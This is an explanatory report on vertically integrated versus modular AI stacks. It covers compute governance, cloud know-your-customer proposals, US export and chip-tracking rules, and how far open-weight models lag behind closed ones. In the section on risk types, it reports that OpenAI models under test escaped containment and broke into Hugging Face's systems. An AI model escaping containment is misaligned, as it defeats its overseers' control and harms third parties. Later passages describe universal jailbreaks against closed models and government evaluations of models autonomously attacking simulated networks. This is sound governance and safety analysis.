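# Integrated and Modular AI Stacks: Consequences for Safety and Governance

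## What are integrated and modular AI stacks, and which exist today?

An AI stack is the set of layers that an AI product depends on. The usual four are chips, the data centres and cloud services that house the chips and rent them out, trained models, and applications. A stack is integrated, or vertically integrated, when one firm owns or controls several of its layers. It is modular when separate firms supply the layers and connect them through markets, contracts and technical interfaces.

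Suppose an office worker asks a question in Slack, a workplace chat application owned by the software firm Salesforce, and the model that answers is Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic rents most of the chips that run Claude. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, it has built software that assigns jobs to chips across its cloud suppliers, choosing among Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Suppose this question goes to a Trainium chip in an Amazon data centre. Amazon designs Trainium, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, as Christopher Cytera of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out. The answer therefore depends on Salesforce, Anthropic, Amazon and TSMC. If the worker had used Google's Gemini app instead, a Google application would have passed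 the question to a Google model, running on Google-designed chips in a data centre that Google operates.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. In the example above, Amazon is upstream of Anthropic, closer to the chip maker, and Salesforce is downstream, closer to the end user. Anthropic is the developer, the firm that trains the model. A deployer puts a model, its own or another firm's, into a product or service, as IBM does when it builds OpenAI's models into its consulting platform. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A chokepoint is a step that all or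 most AI development must pass through, where some party can observe or refuse it.

Integration differs from horizontal concentration, which means that few firms compete within a layer, whether or not they also own other layers. Either can change without the other. If Google sold its chip business, the stack would become more modular, but no layer would gain a new competitor. Concentration among chip makers would fall if ten new firms began to sell GPUs, even though Google would still own the same layers. A stack can therefore be integrated or modular, and its layers concentrated or competitive, which gives four cases.

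| | Separate firms supply the layers | One firm owns several layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Few rivals** | GPUs: Nvidia has well over 80% of the market and sells to cloud companies it does not own | Google: chips, cloud, models and applications, with only a handful of peers |
| **Many rivals** | Products on open-weight models: a start-up downloads one of many models and rents machines from whichever cloud it likes | China's technology groups: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei each combine models with chips, cloud or applications |

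The cells describe markets, so one company can appear in more than one. "Many" is also a generous label for the Chinese groups, since a fair number compete with each other but all are very large.

The structure of an AI stack affects four kinds of risk. Accidents are harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, OpenAI models under test escaped their contained environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital's network. Concentrated power means that a few firms set the terms on which others get compute or models, and become hard for governments to hold to account. Shared failure occurs when many products rely on one supplier, so that its outage or hidden flaw reaches all of them. A firm is systemically important when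 its failure would damage a whole sector or economy. Ownership and rivalry affect these risks differently. If every bank's assistant runs on the same model, a flaw in that model hits every bank, and it hardly matters whether the developer owns its data centres. Confusion over who should have prevented an accident depends far more on how many firms contributed to the product.

### Contracts, stakes and exclusive supply

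Most of the large ties in AI fall somewhere between outright ownership and an ordinary purchase. They include long contracts, equity stakes and exclusive supply, and Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing describe the first two in unusual detail.

Anthropic has promised to pay three cloud companies at least about $276 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Although these are purchases between separate firms, commitments this large prevent Anthropic from changing suppliers the way the word "modular" suggests. But a large contract that is easy to end binds the parties less than a small one that is not. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX give it access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, yet either side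 can end them on 90 days' notice, the first from January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

Money also flows from supplier to customer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon caps its stake in Anthropic at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The notes fund Anthropic's chip rent, and their 9% interest compounds instead of being due in cash. Neither a capped stake nor a loan makes the supplier an owner, but each gives it a reason to care how the customer behaves and some means of influencing it. In a smaller case from the dataset of Cen and colleagues, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, took about 11% of the French developer Mistral and an advisory seat on its strategic committee.

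Exclusive supply is the closest of these to integration, because it shuts out other buyers or sellers without a change of ownership. Exclusivity can also lapse while the firms remain partners. Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, moved a good way towards the modular pole in this way. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and early press reports described its access to OpenAI's technology as exclusive. By April 2026 a trade site was calling the partnership "transactional, not exclusive", although Microsoft keeps access to the technology through 2032.

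### Who owns what in late 2026

Google is the standard example of an integrated firm. *AI 軍備競賽重心轉移* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese press overview from July, counts it as the only company present at all four layers, with its TPU chips, cloud, Gemini models, and applications such as its search engine and office software. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% year over year to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, and the Gemini app has reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

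Common ownership does not guarantee that a firm's divisions will work toward the same goals. 字母榜's *全栈AI，其实是个陷阱？* (2026), a Chinese business analysis that draws here on Reuters reporting, describes Google's cloud division and its research laboratory, DeepMind, competing for scarce TPUs, and project leaders within Gemini falling out over resources. At Alibaba, the team behind the Qwen models asked managers why outside start-ups could easily buy Alibaba's computing power while the team itself ran short. An integrated firm has the authority to coordinate safety across its layers, but its divisions have their own budgets and targets, which may make that coordination harder.

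Amazon and Microsoft entered AI as cloud companies and have since expanded into both chips and models. Amazon designs chips for its data centres, develops software and models to run there, and holds a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft has its own Maia chips and trains its own MAI models, while also offering Anthropic's models on its cloud. It hopes integration will make its systems more efficient. By its own figures, the Maia 200 processes over 30% more text per dollar than Microsoft's newest existing hardware, and tuning hardware and software together raised the throughput of the most-used model in its Copilot assistant by 40%. Cytera sees such chips as complementing Nvidia's GPUs rather than replacing them, and as giving the cloud companies bargaining power. So integration by Google, Amazon and Microsoft has so far left Nvidia's hold on the chip layer largely in place.

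OpenAI already makes models and applications, and is now extending into chips. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, which OpenAI presented as extending its "full-stack platform" from products to models to chips. The chip was ready for manufacture nine months after design began. Deployment was due to start at the end of 2026, with Microsoft among the data-centre partners, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). OpenAI is still some way from owning its whole stack. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that, as of April, its compute came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

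Among large AI developers, Anthropic is the closest to modular. It rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Forlini reports that it warned investors that its main cloud suppliers are also competitors, which could put their own needs first and learn about its business from what it buys. These suppliers are also its investors and customers. To depend on them less, Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. Anthropic will still be leasing, but with more control than an ordinary cloud contract gives it.

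SpaceX built its stack mostly through acquisitions. In February 2026 it acquired Musk's AI company xAI, which owned the Colossus supercomputer and the Grok models. 林 reports that in June it bought the maker of Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor gives SpaceX an application that can use its computing capacity, and SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic, a rival at the model layer.

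Nvidia is moving downstream from chips. In late 2025 it released Nemotron 3, a family of open models that run best on its own hardware. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, supply the most modular part of today's AI stacks by releasing open-weight models. Once the weights are public, any firm can build on them without a continuing tie to the developer. Before it was sold, Cursor adapted Kimi K2.5 into its own coding model, Composer 2.5, which reduced its reliance on expensive models from the leading US developers. The sale therefore put a Chinese model inside an American integrated stack. A developer can also be both open and integrated, as Alibaba is, since it publishes model weights and owns a large cloud business. Meta, the owner of Facebook,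 gave away the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Spark, after competitors had used its open research to catch up.

### Measuring the ties

Cen and colleagues tried to map the links between firms, most of which are missing from lists of who owns what. They started from 36 model developers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract from the pages every relationship it found between two organisations, along with its type, its direction and the layers involved. By October 2026 they had over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis they dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times and relationships that were unclear or had ended, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

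Google has the most links, 1,345, followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). But OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which gives more weight to links with well-connected partners, and Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream. When the researchers ranked actors by how far upstream they sit in the supply of goods and services, TSMC, the chip firm Groq and several companies that rent out data-centre capacity ranked highest instead. US federal agencies and the military were near the bottom.

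The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard tool of competition authorities, measures concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's share. One divided by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is about 18 for chips and compute, in a network of 740 companies, and about 28 for models, in a network of 1,204. Across the whole network, the best-connected tenth of companies account for 80% of the relationships. The trend is less clear. Inequality between companies has grown since late 2023, but the number of equal-firm equivalents has also risen, which by itself would mean less concentration. Both can happen when an industry adds small firms quickly while its leaders sign deals even faster.

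The researchers looked for chokepoints differently, by sorting the network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another and counting each firm's partners outside its own cluster. In chips and compute, Nvidia has the most, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. The top three in models are closer together, with 213 for OpenAI, 177 for Google and 168 for Anthropic. The network is sensitive to the failure of firms like these. But having many outside partners doesn't necessarily let a firm refuse or observe what passes through it, and a firm with few may be able to. TSMC, the furthest upstream of all, has only 27. The count also doesn't measure how badly each partner would fare without the firm.

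These counts of reported relationships are not weighted by money, so a licence between two minor firms counts the same as a $100 billion cloud contract. The researchers expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. The five best-connected firms were also all among the 36 starting points, where the search was most thorough. The search ran in English from San Francisco and covered only pages without paywalls, and about 80% of the relationships rest on a single document. The extraction seems sound. In a random check of 50 relationships, 45 matched their source on every point, four had sources that were no longer available, and one had the wrong status.

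Undisclosed deals are a bigger problem than extraction errors. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US securities regulator during 2026. Both sides named the relationship in four of 18 cases. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, but its prospectus does not name Akamai. If two sets of legally binding disclosures match this poorly, a map drawn from press coverage will have gaps that nobody outside the firms can measure.

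Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. It divides estimated sales of leading AI chips among owners using company accounts, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equal to some 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its own TPUs account for almost 4 million of that (the plausible range is 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American firms.

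The conversion into H100s is rough because it compares chips by rated computing speed, ignoring memory and software. Epoch AI also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. More important for governance, the figures count chips by owner rather than by user, so almost all the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use appears under other companies' names. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. If that rented capacity is counted at all, it is included in its owner's share.

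## Does integration make computing power harder or easier to govern?

Governments can oversee compute more easily than the other things an AI developer needs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace, whereas chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because a frontier model trains on tens of thousands of chips in one place. It is excludable because whoever controls a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable because anyone who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can calculate how much computing took place. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a regulator has fewer suppliers to deal with.

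Integration leaves fewer chokepoints in two senses. First, a regulator has fewer firms to watch. When Google designs the chip, runs the data centre and trains the model, an official with questions about a Gemini training run has one company to ask. Second, fewer independent firms can refuse to supply a developer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX each have some power to stop serving Anthropic, while only upstream firms such as TSMC could do the same to Google.

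Oversight is easier when there are fewer firms to watch, but having fewer firms able to refuse to supply a developer removes a safeguard that might work even if the regulator did nothing. Horizontal concentration helps with both oversight and refusal, because a regulator has fewer firms to watch and a developer turned away by one supplier has fewer alternatives.

### Would a supplier refuse?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, makes the case for keeping independent suppliers in a short essay, *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*. The essay argues that slowing AI is easiest when each layer has very few rivals and different firms own different layers. Having few rivals helps because competitors may race, and racing companies take less care. The essay concedes that AI development may not be a race, but companies that believe it is one may speed up anyway.

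The essay argues that the layers should have separate owners, using the example of an industry made up of five companies, each with a monopoly. One makes GPUs, another writes operating systems, and the others collect training data, train base models and fine-tune them. If any of the five decided that AI was becoming too dangerous, it could withhold its product, and the other four would have no other supplier. AI Impacts thinks this could make progress harder for the other companies, but doesn't think it could halt development. If a single firm owned all five layers, there would be no race, but safety would depend on that firm's caution.

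Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. With five separate monopolies, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With one fully integrated monopoly, it is 10%. If every layer instead has two suppliers, a refusal is effective only when both suppliers in a layer refuse. The chance of that is 1% per layer and about 5% across five layers, which is lower than under the integrated monopoly. Separate ownership therefore helps only if there are almost no rivals within each layer. These results also depend heavily on the independence assumption. Two rivals who see the same alarming evidence might well refuse together, which would raise the 5%, and five companies that all need the revenue might all comply, which would lower the 41%.

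Most layers of real AI stacks are not monopolies. Anthropic could move its jobs to another of its suppliers, so losing one would be expensive but would not stop its work. Operating systems are also a weak bottleneck, since developers mostly run free, open-source software that nobody can withdraw. The layers that resemble the essay's monopolies are further upstream, in chip manufacturing.

A supplier must also be willing to refuse, and the industry's contracts and investments give it strong reasons not to. A cloud company that cut off Anthropic would lose tens of billions of dollars in committed payments and damage its own investment. Nvidia did refuse one customer, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales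 records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia acted only after the government inquired about suspected smuggling, so the case doesn't show that a supplier would decide on its own that a frontier developer's models had become too dangerous.

The Megaspeed case also suggests a more modest reason to value separate suppliers. Even a supplier that would never choose to refuse a customer keeps records that a government can demand, and it can refuse a customer if a government orders it to.

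### What a separate cloud company can check

Banks must already identify their customers, keep records, report suspicious payments and block some of them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government put similar duties on companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Above a set amount of compute, providers would verify customers' identities, keep records, report high-risk customers to the government and deny service to those on a government list.

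Some proposals would govern computing power through cloud providers rather than rely on controls over chip sales alone. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't recall it or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, can end a customer's access and see how much compute the customer uses.

Heim and colleagues later widened the proposal to four roles for the provider. As a securer, the provider protects the customer's model and data from theft. They judge current practice adequate against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider stores usage data it already needs for billing, so that investigators can trace a harmful system to whoever trained it. As a verifier, it checks whether customers' declarations are true. As an enforcer, it limits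 or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Verification is the hardest of these to do well. A provider can identify a customer, and it can often tell training from other work, because a large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy with little traffic to the outside internet. In six interviews, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such data already. Classifiers trained on over 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field have mostly tested jobs they ran themselves on fairly standard software, and a 5% error rate may be far too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. The provider also can't confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without reading the customer's code and data. Some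 newer chips have a sealed area that may eventually let customers prove one such fact while keeping the rest private, but nobody has fully demonstrated the technique in commercial use.

Enforcement has a similar limit. Providers can easily suspend an account, but they cannot identify and block a particular dangerous model without inspecting the customer's work.

### How compute accounting works

Providers can measure the amount of computing much more reliably than its purpose. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and in its simplest form it multiplies four numbers:

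operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × average utilisation × seconds of use

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Billing data gives the number of chips and the hours, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, so only utilisation needs an assumption. A provider can estimate it better by reading the chips' counters or by measuring their memory traffic or power draw.

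Heim and colleagues apply this to the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The order required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. They estimate that reaching it would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, and an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the sum is:

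60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

That overshoots the threshold by more than half, since about 38,000 chips would be enough. The paper does not give the chip speed it used, but 60,000 chips would only just reach the threshold if each peaked at about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A regulator who used 60,000 as the warning level would miss a customer with 40,000 chips who was about to cross the threshold. The result is equally sensitive to utilisation, and at 60% about 21,000 chips would be enough. A provider that wants to be certain can assume 100% utilisation, which gives about 13,000 chips. No customer with fewer H100s than that could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

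President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its reporting duty no longer applies. The arithmetic works for any threshold a government might choose instead.

A customer can try to stay under a threshold by dividing the work among providers. Someone who needs 38,000 chips could rent a third of them from each of three providers, and each would record a total well below 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, and that they report in a common format so that someone can combine the records. Large transfers of data in or out of a cluster can also suggest that a run is continuing elsewhere. In this respect a modular stack is harder to govern than an integrated one, where a single company has the whole run on its own machines and in its own logs.

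### When the cloud and the developer are one firm

All of this assumes that the provider and the developer are different companies. When they are the same, each role changes.

| Role | Developer rents from a separate cloud | Developer owns the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Cloud and customer each protect part of the system | One firm protects all of it |
| Record keeper | Another company holds bills and usage logs | The developer holds its own logs and may have no bills |
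| Verifier | An outsider checks the customer's identity and the size of the job, but not the code | The firm can see everything, but is checking itself |
| Enforcer | An outsider can cut off the account | The firm must decide to stop its own project |

Security may well improve, since there are no longer two companies that can each assume the other has taken care of something. But the other three roles lose the independence that made them useful. There is no customer to identify, so a know-your-customer rule that covers only sales to customers would miss Google's training of Gemini.

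Heim and colleagues saw this problem and argued that the duties must also cover compute a firm uses itself. They said a technology company should not escape the duties by labelling its use internal or failing to call itself a customer. A year earlier, Egan and Heim had been more tentative, saying it could be desirable to make large companies monitor their own use and asking for more research.

Covering internal use closes the legal gap, but someone still has to check what the firm reports. Heim and colleagues argue that when the compute provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, both gain from rapid progress and so have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They include Google, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, so renting compute does not guarantee that a developer is independently monitored. They propose more outside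 scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of the developers they supply. They would also consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

The 2023 order illustrates how little an outsider might see. It required owners to report a cluster only if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and its chips had fast enough connections. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that is about 100,000 H100s. A firm that owned 38,000 could have crossed the training threshold in 90 days on a cluster it had no duty to declare. It would still have had to report the run, but if it didn't, the government's list of clusters would not have shown officials where to look.

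Better reporting rules could fix part of this. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and a registry that records every sale and transfer of advanced chips. A registry works well for a company that buys from Nvidia, because Nvidia's sales records provide a second account of the same chips. It works less well for Google, because most of its compute comes from chips it designed itself. For those chips, the nearest outside record is the manufacturer's.

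Integration has one advantage for a regulator with the legal power to inspect. An integrated developer has the code, training data, test results and hardware logs in one place and can give an inspector all of them, while a separate cloud is independent but knows little about the job beyond its size and general type. If officials have inspectors and the authority to demand records, one integrated firm may therefore be easier to examine than a developer and its four clouds. But if they rely on third parties to notice and report, as the know-your-customer proposals do, integration removes the third party. Even when the firms are separate, a government that wants to compare their records has to tell both sides what to write down, as the gaps between Anthropic's prospectus and its partners' filings show.

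### Chokepoints further upstream

So far integration has gone no further than chip design. Google, Amazon and Microsoft still rely on TSMC to make their chips, as Nvidia does. TSMC depends on ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted close to the processor, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An integrated developer can do without Nvidia or Amazon, but it still needs these suppliers.

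Chip factories offer much less precise control than a cloud company. TSMC knows how many chips each customer ordered, but it can't see what they do after delivery. If it stopped deliveries, the chips already installed would keep running. Integration removes the cloud company, which could stop a particular job at any moment, and leaves the factory, which can only limit future supply.

Regulators can still get strong leverage from controlling future supply, because every developer wants the next generation of chips. Heim and colleagues suggest making access to the most advanced chips depend on a provider's compliance with oversight rules, which would give a firm that supplies its own computing power a reason to let inspectors in. They also discuss a club of countries that would deny chips to places without adequate oversight. This depends on the US and its allies keeping their lead in chipmaking,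 and it could hurt the American chip industry.

US export rules already use the factory in this way, though for a different purpose. Manufacturers and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless the designer qualifies for an exception. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule issued in November 2026 left some designers fewer ways around that presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A Chinese group that designs its own chips and has them made abroad is subject to the check at the factory, however many layers of the AI stack it owns.

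### The US rules on rented compute

The same November rule deals with a gap that modularity created. American law already required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Because this requirement applied to ownership rather than use, it did not stop such a company from renting time on someone else's chips in, for example, Malaysia.

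The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, issued the new control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). However, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the site will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

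"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 34% utilisation, that many would take more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore affects customers far below the scale of a frontier training run, including many who only want to run models. To stop operators from dividing the work, it adds up compute across data centres that are networked to work as one. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts to show people. To use that exemption, an operator needs to know what kind of job its customer is running, the same classification problem that Heim and colleagues describe.

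The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report the chips to the government each month, so Google can keep equipping its own data centre in Singapore without a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the threshold and over how the rule treats the legality of past rentals.

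The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access to rented compute. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This bill is much weaker than the know-your-customer scheme because a provider that wants to keep a profitable customer can choose not to report it.

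### Can chips report where they are?

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad within a year of the law's enactment, so that officials can check whether anyone has diverted them. Commerce could choose a mechanism in the chip's hardware or software, or something as simple as a periodic audit. Rehman, who has no legal background, makes the fair point that a periodic inspection is much easier to prepare for than a surprise one.

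In the strictest version, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone copies the secret key the chip uses to identify itself.

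There is little public evidence that this would work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Although Foster supports the bill, his account is credible because Nvidia had little to gain from telling him this.

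The Chip Security Act may become law soon. In November it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the defence bill that Congress passes every year. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another.

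Tracking shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it, so the remote-access rule matters even if tracking works. Both measures apply to chips abroad, so neither would give the US government any information about an American company training a model on its own chips in Texas.

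## Does a modular stack spread dangerous capability further?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 40 H100 chips, well below the roughly 750 at which the US rule on rented compute starts to apply.

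In a modular stack, someone who couldn't train a highly capable model can still assemble a working system from separate suppliers. They download the weights from a host such as Hugging Face, buy or rent chips, and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of their task. The host doesn't see how the weights are used, the cloud company sees only a small rental, and the developer sees nothing. Smaller models can run without rented chips. An August 2025 entry in Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* reports that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

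Modularity spreads capability mainly where some developer publishes model weights. Without a downloadable model, cheap chips and rented machines would mostly help people who could afford to train their own. Anthropic is the most modular of the large developers, but it keeps its weights private, so nobody can assemble a copy of Claude from parts.

### Services and downloads

When people use a model through its developer's service, every request passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can log usage, screen requests, ban an account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights. Hosts can still delete a model from their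 sites. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that this stops many casual users but not determined ones, who can find another copy. They add that firms building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that the developer can't make them install a fix.

Closed models, whose weights stay private, have flaws too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. These jailbreaks get around a model's safeguards across many topics, but xAI and Google can patch the models.

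A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 model only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By October the model was open-weight, and Epoch AI ranked its cyber skills as the strongest of any open-weight model. The partners therefore had a head start of at most about two months.

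### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the publication of the weights of a model with the same score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was 175 days behind. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, led the index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi and 323 for Ergo. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October.

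The gap between the best open-weight and closed models can change a lot in a few weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a separate Artificial Analysis index in October, against 58 for the best closed model. Before that release the gap had been 12 points. By 4 December it was back to 11 or 12, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The average lag is steadier, with Epoch AI finding in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in October 2025.

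Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, since developers can tune their models to the tests. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Private benchmarks may overstate it, because some testers run open models through outside hosts that can degrade their performance. The measured gap also depends on the subject tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a mix of cyber, coding, science and mathematics tests, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). AISI put the same model five months behind on short cyber tasks.

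For misuse, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous skills matters more than the gap in general ability. AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and seven months earlier on the network. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and AISI can't tell whether models stall there for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber, although Z.ai had reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one benchmark.

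Open models trail by more on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, which the strongest models achieved for about 20. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that, given a way in, it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

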